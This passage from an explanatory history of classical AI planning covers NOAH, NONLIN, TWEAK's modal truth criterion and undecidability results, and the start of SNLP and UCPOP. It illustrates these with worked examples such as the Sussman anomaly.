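At the start Y = 2 is true but Z = 1 is not, so the planner inserts "copy X into Z" before the other two copies. The conditions in the last row of the table are then true in the starting state, so the plan is complete.

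Waldinger's three examples were exchanging two variables, sorting three variables, and a "tricky" blocks-world plan. The exchange has the same pattern as the anomaly, since the first and last steps serve one goal and the middle step serves the other. In INTERPLAN's terms, Z = 1 is a precondition for Y = 1 that must be achieved before X = 2. WARPLAN would add "copy Z into Y" at the end by extension and "copy X into Z" at the start by insertion. But its depth-first search might never reach this plan, because it could propose copying from Y to put 1 into Z, then copying from Z to put 1 into Y, and so on without end. Warren also listed the lack of a check for such loops among the program's deficiencies.

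## NOAH and NONLIN (1975–1977): partly ordered plans and a record of what each effect is for

WARPLAN and Waldinger's planner could insert a step between two others, but they gave every step a fixed place in a single sequence as soon as they added it. Earl Sacerdoti at SRI removed that requirement in his planner NOAH (Nets of Action Hierarchies), which leaves two steps unordered until there is a reason to put one before the other. In *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, Sacerdoti (1975) argues that people think of plans as sequences because they usually carry them out one step at a time, and that a plan itself does not have to be a sequence. Tate (1983), in *The Less Obvious Side of NONLIN*, traces all later planners of this type back to NOAH.

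### Leaving the order open

A partial-order plan is a set of steps and a list of which steps must come before which others. Cohen's example is making coffee, which has four steps: grind the coffee, boil the water, put the coffee in the filter, and pour the water through it. The coffee must be ground before it goes into the filter, and pouring comes last, but the water can boil at any time before the pouring. This one plan therefore covers three sequences, and the planner does not have to choose among them. A plan with ten unordered steps covers every possible sequence of those steps.

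NOAH delays ordering steps because an arbitrary order can be wrong. If a planner chooses to paint the ladder first, the problem appears only when it gets to the ceiling, and it then has to go back. HACKER and INTERPLAN choose an order early and go back when it fails. Cohen describes NOAH's policy as the alternative assumption, that leaving steps unordered is better than ordering them arbitrarily. The policy also removes the duplicate plans that Warren disliked in WARPLAN's search.

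A partial-order plan also gives the planner more to check. In a single sequence, a fact is either true or false just before a given step, but in a partial-order plan, whether it is true can depend on an order the planner hasn't chosen yet. *Towards a Theory of Conflict Detection and Resolution in Nonlinear Plans* describes the resulting problem, in which the planner has to decide whether every sequence the plan allows would work, and resolve the conflict if one would not.

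### The procedural net

Sacerdoti developed NOAH for SRI's Computer-Based Consultant, which was meant to guide an inexperienced mechanic through a job in ordinary English. Nilsson (1975), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the version demonstrated in April 1975 could help an apprentice assemble a small air compressor. To find out what such a system would have to do, the SRI group recorded expert mechanics advising novices from another room, with only still television pictures of the work.

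As a consultant, NOAH had to adjust the detail of its instructions to the user. It could tell a trained engineer to bolt the mounting bracket to the frame, and could break the same job into smaller steps for a beginner. Sacerdoti (1975) explains in *A Structure For Plans and Behavior* that NOAH therefore planned a task at several levels of detail and kept them all. If the user needed more detail than expected, or something went wrong, NOAH could continue planning from that point.

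Sacerdoti called the structure that holds these levels the procedural net. It starts as one node that stands for the whole goal. NOAH expands this node into several more detailed nodes, expands those in turn, and stops when every node is an action that the apprentice (or a robot hand) can carry out directly. When the order of two nodes is undecided, NOAH puts them on parallel branches between a "split" node and a "join" node.

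Each node also has an add list and a delete list, like a STRIPS action, and a pointer to functions that can expand it. The user writes these functions in a language called SOUP (Semantics of User's Problem), whereas HACKER works out its own methods for handling blocks. The blocks world needs only two functions. One expands "get X onto Y" into clearing X and clearing Y, in either order, and then moving X onto Y. The other expands "clear X" into clearing the block on X and then putting it somewhere else.

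After NOAH has expanded all the nodes at one level, it builds a table of multiple effects for the new level. The table has an entry for each fact that more than one node makes true or false. Programs called critics then use the table to look for problems:

| Critic | What it looks for | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve conflicts | A step on one branch deletes a fact that a step on another branch needs | Orders the steps so that the fact is still true when the plan needs it |
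| Use existing objects | A placeholder stands for an object that NOAH has not chosen yet | Substitutes a real object once there is a clear choice |
| Eliminate redundant preconditions | The plan contains the same operation twice where once is enough | Removes one of the two |

Cohen compares the first critic to HACKER's procedure for reordering goals. HACKER has to change an order it has already chosen, whereas NOAH adds an order where there was none.

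### The anomaly, round by round

The Sussman anomaly starts with block C on block A and block B beside them, and the goal is on(A, B) and on(B, C). In the first round, NOAH has one node for the whole goal. In the second, it has two unordered nodes, one for each half of the goal. The critics find nothing to correct in either round.

In the third round, NOAH expands each half into two clearings and a move, which makes six nodes. The table of multiple effects now has two entries:

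| Fact | Nodes that make it true | Node that makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| clear(B) | "Clear B" on each branch | "A onto B" |
| clear(C) | "Clear C" | "B onto C" |

The entry for clear(C) is not a conflict, because the step that deletes the fact, "B onto C", is also the step that needs it. The entry for clear(B) shows a conflict, because "A onto B" deletes a fact that "B onto C" needs, and the two moves are on parallel branches. The critic for conflicts puts "A onto B" after "B onto C". B then stays clear until A is placed on it, so a single "clear B" serves both moves, and the critic for redundant preconditions removes the other one.

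In the fourth round, only "clear A" needs expanding, since B and C have been clear from the start. NOAH has to clear C and then move it, using a placeholder for the still-undecided destination. This creates a new conflict, because "B onto C" deletes clear(C), which must hold for C to be moved. The critic puts C's move before "B onto C", and the second "clear C" disappears as redundant. The placeholder cannot be B, which has to be clear for its own move, so the table is the obvious choice.

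| Round | Nodes | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Achieve on(A, B) and on(B, C) | |
| 2 | Achieve on(A, B); achieve on(B, C) | None |
| 3, expanded | Clear A, clear B, A onto B; clear B, clear C, B onto C | Each move after its own two clearings |
| 3, criticized | Clear A, clear B, clear C, B onto C, A onto B | The same, and B onto C before A onto B |
| 4, expanded | Clear C, C to somewhere; clear B, clear C, B onto C; A onto B | C to somewhere before A onto B; B onto C before A onto B |
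| 4, criticized | Clear B, clear C, C to the table, B onto C, A onto B | C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B |

This is the three-move solution. In the third round, NOAH orders "B onto C" before "A onto B", as HACKER does when it swaps the two goals. HACKER then gets stuck because its swap also puts C's move after "B onto C". NOAH orders only the two moves that conflict, leaving "Clear A" free to go before or after "B onto C" until it finds in the fourth round that "Clear A" must go first.

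Each conflict in this puzzle has only one possible repair. B and C are clear in the starting state, so a step that deletes one of these facts cannot go before the fact becomes true and must come after the step that needs it. The anomaly therefore does not test how NOAH handles a conflict with two possible repairs.

### Decisions that NOAH could not take back

Tate studied the case where one step supplies a fact, another step needs it, and a third step, not yet ordered, deletes it. The third step can go after the step that needs the fact or before the step that supplies it. Tate found that NOAH always made this choice the same way and kept no record of the alternative. If the choice was wrong, NOAH could not go back and change it, so it could not solve some simple block-pushing tasks.

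Cohen supports this in milder terms, writing that a critic usually has only one corrective action available and that NOAH had "only a limited ability to backtrack on failure". He mentions one exception, in which a SOUP function can make NOAH develop alternative expansions side by side until one proves simpler than the other.

Tate listed two more decisions that NOAH should have been able to reverse: the choice among several methods for expanding a node, and the merging of two nodes by the critic for redundant preconditions. Merging two "clear B" nodes is right if B stays clear between the two moves that need it. If another block has to sit on B in between, one clearing cannot serve both moves, but NOAH cannot separate the nodes once it has merged them.

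Tate also found that when NOAH worked out whether a fact was true at a given point in the plan, it sometimes failed to account for steps on parallel branches, which might come first and change the fact. He made these criticisms in papers presenting his own planner, but he accepted Sacerdoti's principle that a planner should order steps only when the purpose of the plan requires it, and he called his program a development of NOAH.

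### NONLIN's goal structure

NONLIN was part of an Edinburgh project that combined artificial intelligence with operations research, the study of how to organize large undertakings efficiently. Operations researchers already had good methods for scheduling a project from a network showing which jobs must come before which. Critical path analysis, for example, finds where extra resources would speed up the work most. But people still drew the networks by hand, and Tate (1976), in *Project Planning Using a Hierarchic Non-Linear Planner*, wanted a program to help produce them. The network needed as few orderings as possible, because jobs with no required order between them can be done at the same time.

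NONLIN follows the same basic cycle as NOAH: expand a node, correct any conflicts, and repeat until no node needs expanding. But it adds a second record beside the table of multiple effects, which Tate called the goal structure. For each fact that a step needs, the goal structure lists the step that needs it and the steps that supply it, which Tate called contributors. One of his examples comes from building a house:

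| Fact | Needed at | Contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding erected | Step 6 | Step 4 |

The period from step 4 to step 6 is the range of this fact, the equivalent of a holding period in INTERPLAN. Triangle tables held similar information only for finished plans, but NONLIN keeps it up to date while the plan is incomplete and partly ordered, and uses it to decide which orderings to add. Around 1991, "Systematic Nonlinear Planning", the paper behind the planner SNLP, formally defined a similar record, the causal link.

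NONLIN orders two steps only if one supplies a condition for the other, or if one would interfere with a fact during that fact's range and has to go outside it. Tate let the person describing a task state who is responsible for each condition. In his description of decorating, the decorator paints before sanding and varnishing the floors, and is responsible for both. Plastering has to wait for the rough wiring, but wiring is somebody else's job. NONLIN adds steps only to meet conditions that the trade itself has to bring about, so for the wiring it adds just an ordering, once the electrician's part of the plan contains the step.

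Tate tried this on a house with 22 jobs, and NONLIN produced the network in 20 seconds. He noted that planning was very simple here because no job in the description undid another. He observed that building is mainly constructive, and he expected the few conflicts to come from things like scaffolding. The example shows that NONLIN could derive a network from descriptions by separate trades, but it does not test how the program repaired conflicts.

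### Two orderings for every clash

To illustrate the repair, suppose that step 6 in the scaffolding example is bricklaying and step 9 is digging a trench at the foot of the same wall. Digging requires the wall to be free of scaffolding, which step 8 ensures. There are now two ranges for the same fact. The scaffolding must be up from step 4 to step 6 and down from step 8 to step 9.

If step 4 comes before step 6 and step 8 before step 9, there are six ways to order the four steps. Four of them mix the two pairs, and each of those leaves either the bricklayers without scaffolding or the diggers with scaffolding in their way. Only two orders work:

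| Ordering that NONLIN adds | Resulting sequence |
|---|---|
| Step 6 before step 8 | Put up the scaffolding, lay the bricks, clear the wall, dig the trench |
| Step 9 before step 4 | Clear the wall, dig the trench, put up the scaffolding, lay the bricks |

When two ranges clash, NONLIN can generally link the end of either one to the beginning of the other, unless the plan already orders those steps the opposite way. These two alternatives are enough for each clashing pair. NONLIN continues with one and keeps the other in case the first fails.

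Keeping the second alternative matters because a problem with the first may appear only later. Suppose a planner orders step 6 before step 8 and then finds, at a finer level of detail, that the bricklayers need the trench to be finished before they start. Step 9 must now come before step 6, which contradicts the ordering just added. A planner that kept no alternative would fail here, but NONLIN can go back and put step 9 before step 4.

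Tate expected the first choice to succeed in most cases, because NONLIN avoids many of the choices that linear planners make. When it failed, the search could still be long, because many later orderings might depend on one bad choice near the start. Tate's colleague Lesley Daniel was working on a "decision graph" that would record which parts of a plan depended on which choices, so that NONLIN could undo only the affected parts.

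### Facts that may or may not be true

Before NONLIN adds steps to achieve a fact, it checks whether the fact already holds at that point in the plan. Because the plan is only partly ordered, the answer can be true, false or undecided. NONLIN examines the last step to change the fact on each branch leading to that point, and any steps that change it on parallel branches. The fact is definitely true if at least one of the examined steps leading to that point makes it true and none of the examined steps makes it false. It is definitely false in the opposite case. Otherwise it is undecided, and NONLIN can try to settle it by adding an ordering between steps.

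This means that a step for one goal can also serve another. Suppose A is on B, and B, C and D sit separately on the table. The goal is on(A, C) and on(B, D). B must be clear before it can move onto D, and moving A onto C will clear it. NONLIN can put "A onto C" before "B onto D" and use this effect, so the plan needs only two moves. According to Tate, NOAH could not take advantage of helpful effects on parallel branches.

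When a goal is already true, NONLIN marks it as a "phantom" and adds no steps for it. The goal structure still records which step, or which part of the starting state, makes it true. If the planner later has to undo that fact, it can turn the phantom back into an ordinary goal and achieve it again.

Tate's worked example in the 1976 report depends on this. It has the same goal as the anomaly but starts with A on B, and B and C on the table. STRIPS and HACKER both reach this position when they achieve on(A, B) first.

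| Round | What NONLIN does | Clash | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creates goals on(A, B) and on(B, C), unordered | | |
| 2 | Marks on(A, B) as a phantom; expands on(B, C) into clear B, clear C, B onto C | | |
| 3 | Marks clear C as a phantom; expands clear B into clear A, A to the table | | |
| 4 | Records the effects of A to the table | This move undoes on(A, B) | Make on(A, B) an ordinary goal again, to achieve after this move |
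| 5 | Expands on(A, B) into clear A, clear B, A onto B | | |
| 6 | Records the effects of A onto B | This move deletes clear(B), needed for B onto C | Put A onto B after B onto C |

The program ran for about seven seconds and found the best plan, which moves A to the table, B onto C, and then A onto B. For each clash, only one ordering was compatible with the rest of the plan. HACKER would have rejected the move in round 4 because on(A, B) was protected. NONLIN does not protect a fact just because it is currently true. The goal requires on(A, B) only at the end, so the plan can undo it and restore it before then.

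### What NONLIN leaves unprotected

The goal structure for the finished plan has these entries, apart from a few facts about A, B and C that the starting state supplies and no step changes before the plan uses them:

| Fact | Needed for | Contributor |
|---|---|---|
| on(A, B) | A to the table | Starting state |
| clear(B) | B onto C | A to the table |
| clear(B) | A onto B | A to the table |
| on(A, table) | A onto B | A to the table |
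| on(A, B) | The goal | A onto B |
| on(B, C) | The goal | B onto C |

The three moves also make five facts false. Moving A to the table deletes on(A, B). Moving B onto C deletes on(B, table) and clear(C), and moving A onto B deletes on(A, table) and clear(B). Neither the steps nor the goal requires any of these facts to be false, so the goal structure does not record the deletions.

Tate accordingly called an effect of a step important if it satisfies a condition on a later step or on the goal, and unimportant otherwise. Fikes and his colleagues had made much the same distinction in 1972, but in NONLIN it determines which effects the planner protects. Tate writes that the program's corrections for clashes depend on the important effects, and adds, "Unimportant effects are therefore ignored."

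NONLIN "ignores" an unimportant effect only in the sense that it does nothing to keep the effect in place. It still checks whether the effect damages something that the plan needs. When A lands on B in Tate's example, the loss of clear(B) serves no purpose, but it would have spoiled the range of clear(B) if it had come before "B onto C". NONLIN caught this clash in round 6. Whenever it adds an effect to the plan, it checks whether a parallel step gives the same fact the opposite value and whether the new effect could fall within a range that requires the opposite value.

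NOAH had no way to make this distinction. If it introduced a step to achieve a condition for a later step, it tried to keep every effect of the first step true until the later step, including effects that nothing needed. Tate pointed out that NOAH might therefore find no ordering for a problem that has a solution.

In the scaffolding example, suppose the workers who put up the scaffolding in step 4 leave spare poles on the ground. In step 6, the bricklayers need both the scaffolding and clear ground for stacking bricks. Step 5, removing the spare poles, therefore has to come after step 4 and before step 6.

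| Effect of step 4 | Needed by step 6? | Under NOAH's rule | In NONLIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding is up | Yes | Must stay true until step 6 | Must stay true until step 6 |
| Spare poles on the ground | No | Must stay true until step 6 | Any step may undo it |

Under NOAH's rule, step 5 cannot go between steps 4 and 6, because it would remove the poles. It has no other useful place, so no plan exists. In NONLIN, the only range that starts at step 4 is the one for the scaffolding. Clear ground has its own range, from step 5 to step 6, and step 4 would interfere if it fell within that range, because it leaves poles on the ground. NONLIN can therefore order the steps 4, 5, 6.

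The blocks anomaly doesn't expose this weakness, because the unneeded effect of moving C off A is that C is on the table, where it stays for the rest of the plan. NOAH's protection of that fact is therefore unnecessary but harmless. The extra protection does harm only when the plan has to undo an incidental effect of the first step.

NONLIN has no range to protect for an unimportant effect, so it can also leave two such effects in conflict. Suppose that one job on the site leaves the gate open, another leaves it shut, and neither the goal nor any other job depends on the gate. Tate's procedure finds nothing to correct and leaves the jobs unordered, so the scheduler can let them overlap. The gate will be open or shut at the end of the day depending on which job finishes last, and NONLIN would treat either result as a success.

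## TWEAK (1985): an exact test for whether a needed fact has been undone

NOAH and NONLIN could repair conflicts in partly ordered plans, but neither came with a clear statement of the conditions under which it worked. David Chapman, a master's student at MIT, encountered this problem when he wanted a planner as one component of a larger problem-solver. He had heard that NOAH was the state of the art and decided to copy it exactly. After four readings of Sacerdoti's paper and three misconceived versions, Chapman had "a planner that worked, but no idea why". He quotes Sacerdoti's admission that he had developed NOAH's basic operations ad hoc and had not tried to justify them.

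A component has to be reliable, so Chapman simplified the program until he could prove theorems about it. The result, TWEAK, had few new features but a precise definition. Other designers were slow to follow. In 1989, *Towards a Theory of Conflict Detection and Resolution in Nonlinear Plans* reported that each new planner still came with its own account of conflicts, and that some designers had apparently given up generality without mentioning it.

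### Incomplete plans

While TWEAK is working, its plan can leave open the order of some steps, as in NOAH, and the objects they involve. For example, a step may put A onto x, where x is a variable that stands for a block the planner hasn't chosen. TWEAK narrows these choices by adding constraints. A constraint can put one step before another, or make two names refer to the same object or to different objects.

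A completion of a plan fills in what is still open by putting the steps in a single sequence and giving every variable a particular object, without adding steps. Chapman calls a fact necessarily true at some point in the plan if it is true there in every completion, and possibly true if it is true there in at least one. Right after the step that puts A onto x, on(A, B) is possibly true. It becomes necessarily true if the planner makes x the same block as B.

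TWEAK stops when every completion of its plan solves the problem, so whoever carries out the plan can pick any of them. There are usually far too many completions to check one by one, so Chapman needed a test that works on the incomplete plan itself.

### The modal truth criterion

An obvious test is to look for an earlier step that supplies the fact, and then make sure that no step that could come in between could delete it. Any fact that passes this test is necessarily true, but some necessarily true facts fail it. Suppose a plan has three steps in a fixed order:

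1. Take A off B.
2. Put D onto x.
3. Take D off x.

B is clear at the end of every completion, although step 2 might delete the clear(B) that step 1 supplied. If x is B, step 2 deletes clear(B) and step 3 restores it. If x is another block, no step after step 1 changes whether B is clear.

Chapman's test, the modal truth criterion, covers such cases ("modal" is the logicians' word for matters of necessity and possibility). A fact p is necessarily true at a point s in the plan if and only if two conditions hold:

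1. At some point t, which is s itself or necessarily comes before s, a step or the starting state necessarily supplies p.
2. Take any step C that possibly comes before s, and any fact q that C deletes and that is possibly the same fact as p. Then some step W necessarily comes between C and s, and W supplies a fact r that is the same as p in every completion where q is the same as p.

In plain words, some earlier step certainly supplies the fact, and every step that might undo it is followed by a step that restores it. Chapman calls the point t an establisher and the restoring step W a white knight. A clobberer is a step C that might delete the fact and has no white knight after it. A deletion before the establisher does no harm, because the step that supplies the fact then acts as the white knight.

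Kambhampati and Nau (1996), in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, give a plan, due to Mark Drummond, that is small enough to test by hand. In each of its two pairs of steps, one step deletes a fact and a later one restores it. As an illustration, suppose two drivers deliver to a building site. Each presses a button to open the gate and later presses another to shut it, and both buttons work whether the gate is open or shut. The plan puts each driver's "open" before the same driver's "shut" and orders nothing else. The fact to test is whether the gate is shut at the end of the day.

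Driver 1's "shut" supplies the fact and always comes before the end of the day, so the plan has an establisher. Two steps delete the fact:

| Step that deletes "gate shut" | Step that restores it | Always between that step and the end of the day? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 opens | Driver 1 shuts | Yes |
| Driver 2 opens | Driver 2 shuts | Yes |

The criterion holds, so the gate is necessarily shut. The plan has six completions, and each ends with somebody shutting the gate. If the plan did not order driver 2's two steps, the criterion would fail, because no "shut" would necessarily follow driver 2's "open". Driver 2 could then open the gate last and leave it open.

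The obvious test rejects the original plan because, whichever driver's "shut" it takes as the supplier, the other driver might open the gate afterwards. Some researchers had tried to simplify the criterion by dropping the white knight. Kambhampati and Nau suspect that Chapman misled them by introducing the white knight with a plan that contained variables, but the gate plan needs it and has no variables. NONLIN's check for whether a fact holds also accepts the gate plan, and Kambhampati and Nau credit Tate with the first use of such a condition. But NONLIN did not handle plans with undecided objects.

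For a plan with n steps, the criterion requires looking at roughly n³ combinations of establisher, possible clobberer and white knight. With ten steps, that is about a thousand combinations instead of 3.6 million sequences. (Kambhampati and Nau mention some difficulties in Chapman's argument for this efficiency, which other researchers later cleared up.)

Chapman proved the criterion by constructing completions. If the plan has no establisher for p, he puts every step that can follow s after it and binds each undecided variable to a different object not mentioned in the plan, so that no earlier step supplies p. If the plan has a clobberer C, he puts C before s, makes q the same fact as p, and keeps every other step from restoring p in between. In both completions, p is false. If the plan has an establisher and no clobberer, any step that deletes p before s is followed by one that restores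 it before s. Since the plan has finitely many steps, the last change to p before s must make it true.

The proof needs an unlimited supply of objects because it uses new ones for the undecided variables. Chapman shows that the criterion can fail if a variable has only a fixed list of possible values. Suppose one step paints door x and another paints door y, x and y must be different, and the only doors are 1 and 2. Door 1 ends up painted in every completion, but neither step necessarily paints it, so the plan has no establisher. TWEAK therefore does not let users restrict a variable to a list of values.

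### Turning the test into repairs

Written in symbols, the criterion is:

∃t [t ≤ s ∧ supplies(t, p)] ∧ ∀C ∀q [deletes(C, q) → (s < C ∨ q ≠ p ∨ ∃W ∃r (C < W < s ∧ supplies(W, r) ∧ (q = p → r = p)))]

Here "<" means "necessarily before", and the relations between facts must also hold in every completion. Chapman reads this formula as instructions for making p true. Where it contains "there is" or "or", the planner makes a choice. Where it contains "for every", the planner goes through all the cases, and where it contains "and", the planner has to do both things. This gives a complete list of repairs:

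| Part of the formula | Repair | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| supplies(t, p) | Establishment | Uses an existing step or the starting state to supply p, or adds a new step that does |
| s < C | Promotion | Orders the clobberer after the point where the plan needs p |
| q ≠ p | Separation | Makes the two descriptions refer to different objects |
| C < W < s | White knight | Puts a step that restores p between the clobberer and s |
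| C < W < s, where W is the step that supplied p | Demotion | Orders the clobberer before the step that supplies p |

For example, a step that puts D onto x endangers clear(B) only if x could be B. The planner can rule this out by separation, which requires x and B to be different blocks, without fixing the order of the steps.

Since the criterion is necessary as well as sufficient, any plan in which p is necessarily true must satisfy one of the alternatives in the formula. The only other option is to remove the clobberer, and Chapman argues that the planner never needs to. The planner added each step to achieve some goal, and if a step was a mistake, the search will reach the plan without it by another route.

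Chapman also used the list to compare earlier planners, and concluded that those for conjunctive goals all work in much the same way. A linear planner that moves a step within its sequence does what TWEAK does by adding an ordering. He calls HACKER's swap "block promotion" because it moves a step together with all the steps that prepare for it. He found no clear precedent for separation, so it may be new in TWEAK.

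Chapman's "promotion" moves a step later, while Tate's "promoting" in INTERPLAN moves a goal earlier, but both words can describe the same change. In the anomaly, Tate promotes clear(A) so that the planner achieves it before B goes onto C, and Chapman promotes the step "B onto C" so that it comes after C has moved off A.

Chapman considered the white knight nearly useless as a repair, although it is a necessary part of the criterion. If the restoring step turns out to supply p, the planner could have used it as the establisher. If it doesn't, then q and p must be different facts, and separation would have been enough. His own program never uses the white knight. Kambhampati and Nau report a planner, MP-I, that does, but only with steps already in the plan, and it ran significantly faster in some domains.

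### The anomaly in TWEAK

Chapman goes through TWEAK's solution to the Sussman anomaly on the assumption that the program guesses right at every choice:

| Fact that fails the test | Why it fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| on(A, B) at the end | No step supplies it | Add "A onto B" |
| on(B, C) at the end | No step supplies it | Add "B onto C" |
| clear(B) before "B onto C" | "A onto B" might come first and delete it | Promote "A onto B" |
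| clear(A) before "A onto B" | No step supplies it | Add "C to the table" |
| clear(C) before "C to the table" | "B onto C" might come first and delete it | Promote "B onto C" |

The two promotions put C's move first, then "B onto C", then "A onto B". Demotion would not have worked in either case, because the starting state supplies clear(B) and clear(C), and no step can come before it. Nor would separation, because the facts already name particular blocks.

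In the finished plan, A and B are no longer on the table, but TWEAK never checks whether that matters. It applies the criterion only to the plan's goals, which Chapman defines as the facts required at the end and the preconditions of the plan's steps. The criterion works for any fact at any point in a plan, so the limit comes from Chapman's choice of what to test.

Adding constraints cannot undo a goal that TWEAK has already achieved, because a fact that is true in every completion stays true when a constraint rules some completions out. A new step, however, can delete achieved facts and has preconditions of its own. TWEAK therefore prefers constraints to new steps.

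### What Chapman proved about planning

Chapman's main theorem is that any plan TWEAK returns solves the problem, and that if TWEAK reports failure or runs forever, the problem has no solution. So TWEAK finds a plan whenever one exists, which neither STRIPS nor NOAH could guarantee.

The theorem relies on a breadth-first search, which examines all the plans that are a given number of changes away before going further. Chapman admits that this takes too much computation for general use. The theorem also relies on a very simple kind of action, whose effects never depend on the state and are all listed in its description. If B is sitting on A and someone moves A to another room, TWEAK cannot represent that B moves too unless the action's description mentions B.

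TWEAK can run forever on small problems. Suppose one action needs g and supplies h, another needs h and supplies g, and both facts are false at the start. To get g, TWEAK adds a step that needs h, then a step that supplies h and needs g, and so on without end. Chapman proved that no planner can always stop with a correct answer. In his first undecidability theorem, he shows how to write any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) as a planning problem. Each rule of the machine becomes an action, the facts describe the tape and the machine's internal state, and the goal is the halting state. A plan is then a record of a computation that halts. Since no program can decide for every machine whether it halts, no program can decide for every planning problem whether a plan exists.

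This proof needs an infinite starting state, because the machine's tape is infinite and each square requires its own facts. Chapman pointed this out and left open whether planning is decidable when the starting state is finite. He also noted that the planner never has to backtrack on these problems, which are hard because the shortest plan can be arbitrarily long.

Chapman's second undecidability theorem drops the assumption of an infinite starting state, but it requires actions whose effects depend on the current state, such as adding one to a counter.

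The intractability theorem is about the test. Chapman illustrates it with an example he credits to David McAllester, in which a block D has room for two others. The plan has three unordered steps that put A, B and C onto D, and each needs room for at least one more block. The starting state provides that room for A. Putting B onto D uses only one of the two places, so it does not remove A's precondition, and neither does putting C onto D. The criterion considers one possible clobberer at a time, so the precondition counts as safe under it. But if B and C both go first, there is no room for A.

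TWEAK cannot represent the blocks world that Sussman used in 1973, because HACKER's blocks could each hold two others. The two obvious ways Chapman saw to extend the criterion were to check all the completions or all the sets of steps that might act together, but the number of either grows exponentially with the size of the plan.

He then proved that a fast general test is unlikely to exist. The proof encodes a logical formula in a plan whose actions have different effects depending on whether their preconditions hold. Unordered steps each make one variable of the formula true, so the steps that come before a checking step determine which case it checks. A particular fact is necessarily true at the end of the plan exactly when the formula is true in every case. No known method decides this for all formulas in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the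 formula's length.

Chapman took this as evidence that efficient general-purpose planning with richer actions might be impossible. He suggested writing a separate test for each common kind of situation. For resources such as space on a block, the amount left at a point s is at least the earlier amount, minus whatever could be used by steps that might come in between, plus whatever will be added by steps that must come in between. For block D, this lower bound is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the test correctly shows that A might have no room.

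### Undecidability depends on the language

Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995) showed in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* that the answer to Chapman's open question depends on what the notation allows. A function symbol builds new names from old ones without limit, as in "the number after n". A negative precondition requires a fact to be false.

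| What the notation allows | Starting state | Can a program always decide whether a plan exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Function symbols | Finite or infinite | No, unless further restrictions apply |
| No function symbols, but infinitely many named objects | Infinite | No |
| The same, with delete lists or negative preconditions | Finite | No |
| The same, without delete lists or negative preconditions | Finite | Yes |
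| No function symbols, finitely many named objects | Finite | Yes |

Chapman's infinite-tape proof belongs in the second row, and his open question concerns the third and fourth. A finite starting state does not settle the question when the supply of objects is infinite, because an action can introduce an object not mentioned before.

Most puzzles belong in the last row. A finite set of objects and relations gives only finitely many possible states, so a program can search them all and stop. Deciding can still take a very long time. Erol and colleagues show that when the actions are part of the problem, the worst cases need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

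Erol and colleagues also argue from the proof of Chapman's second undecidability theorem that it concerns function symbols, which Chapman needs for his counters, and not conditional effects, as some researchers had thought. Conditional effects occur only if some condition holds when the action takes place. Allowing them changes none of Erol and colleagues' own results on whether planning is decidable or how hard it is in the worst case. When the planner knows the starting state in full, it can replace each conditional action with several ordinary ones.

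### Planning without the criterion

Chapman stated the criterion for possible truth by swapping "necessary" and "possible" throughout the criterion for necessary truth. Kambhampati and Nau show that this version is wrong. In their counterexample, A and B start on the table, and the plan has two unordered steps, "A onto B" and "A from B to the table". The swapped criterion makes on(A, B) possibly true at the end, because "A onto B" could come last. But that order can't be executed, because A isn't on B when the plan tries to move it from B to the table. The only executable order puts A on B and then moves it back to the table, so on(A, B) is false at the end.

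The original version avoids this problem because TWEAK tests every precondition of every step, and if each one holds in every completion, they all hold together. This doesn't follow for possible truth, since one precondition may hold in one completion and another only in a different one. Kambhampati and Nau prove that possible truth is NP-hard, so it has no polynomial-time test unless P = NP.

Their main reply concerns the purpose of the test. TWEAK uses the criterion to decide when to stop, to choose the next goal, and to work out repairs. Kambhampati and Nau argue that a planner can do all three without it:

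| Use of the criterion | What a planner can do instead |
|---|---|
| Deciding when to stop | Pick any one completion, check it step by step, and return it if it works |
| Choosing the next goal | Take the goals in any order |
| Working out repairs | Use a simpler test without white knights, and order steps more tightly |

Checking a single sequence is quick. A planner that stops once it finds one sequence that works will stop on any plan that TWEAK would accept, and possibly earlier.

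The intractability theorem shows that a certain question about partly ordered plans is hard. A planner can avoid that question, so the theorem does not show that partial-order planners cannot handle richer actions. Kambhampati and Nau write that misreadings of the theorem slowed research on such actions and discouraged some learning researchers from using partial-order planners. Their counterexample is UCPOP, a 1992 planner that allows conditional effects and needs only polynomial time for each round of planning.

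Fast rounds do not make planning fast overall, because the total time also depends on how many rounds the planner needs. Chapman had made a related point about linear planners, which avoid the hard test. He expected them to take exponential time anyway because of extra backtracking. He based this on intuition and experience, and said that nobody had proved it. Kambhampati and Nau agree that the trade-off between the time per round and the number of rounds is what matters.

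The criterion is still useful to someone who wants a partly ordered plan, as Tate did for building projects. A planner without white knights needs a single "shut" that no later "open" can undo. For the two deliveries, it would have to add an ordering, such as driver 1's "open" before driver 2's "shut", which rules out the sequence in which driver 2 comes and goes first. The criterion shows that this ordering is unnecessary. A program can remove orderings from a finished plan one at a time, using the criterion to check that every sequence the plan allows still works. This takes polynomial time, and for the deliveries it restores the excluded sequence.

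## SNLP and UCPOP (1991–1992): causal links and threats

TWEAK decides whether a needed fact holds by looking at every step that might affect it. A planner can avoid that work by recording which step will supply each needed fact and preventing other steps from undoing the fact before it is used. NONLIN's goal structure was already such a record. McAllester and Rosenblatt (1991), in *Systematic Nonlinear Planning*, turned NONLIN's procedure into a short algorithm, SNLP. They point out that NONLIN never had to determine whether a precondition holds in every sequence that an unfinished plan allows, so it did not need Chapman's criterion. McAllester (1995), in *Course Notes on Nonlinear Planning*, recalls that SNLP first appeared in the notes for a graduate course at MIT.

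In 1992 Scott Penberthy of IBM and Daniel Weld of the University of Washington extended the approach to actions whose effects depend on the circumstances. In *UCPOP*, they observe that the rigorously described planners either accepted only STRIPS-style actions, as TWEAK and SNLP did, or kept the steps of a plan in a single sequence. Drew McDermott, who had built a single-sequence planner for richer actions, thought that anyone who wanted a completeness theorem should do the same. Penberthy and Weld designed UCPOP, a partial-order planner with conditional effects and universal quantification, to show that he was wrong.

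### What a plan contains

In both planners a plan has four parts:

| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | The actions in the plan | Move B from x onto C |
| Orderings | Which step must come before which | "B onto C" before "A onto B" |
| Bindings | Which variables must, or must not, stand for the same object | x is the table |
| Causal links | Which step supplies a fact to which other step | The starting state supplies clear(B) to "B onto C" |

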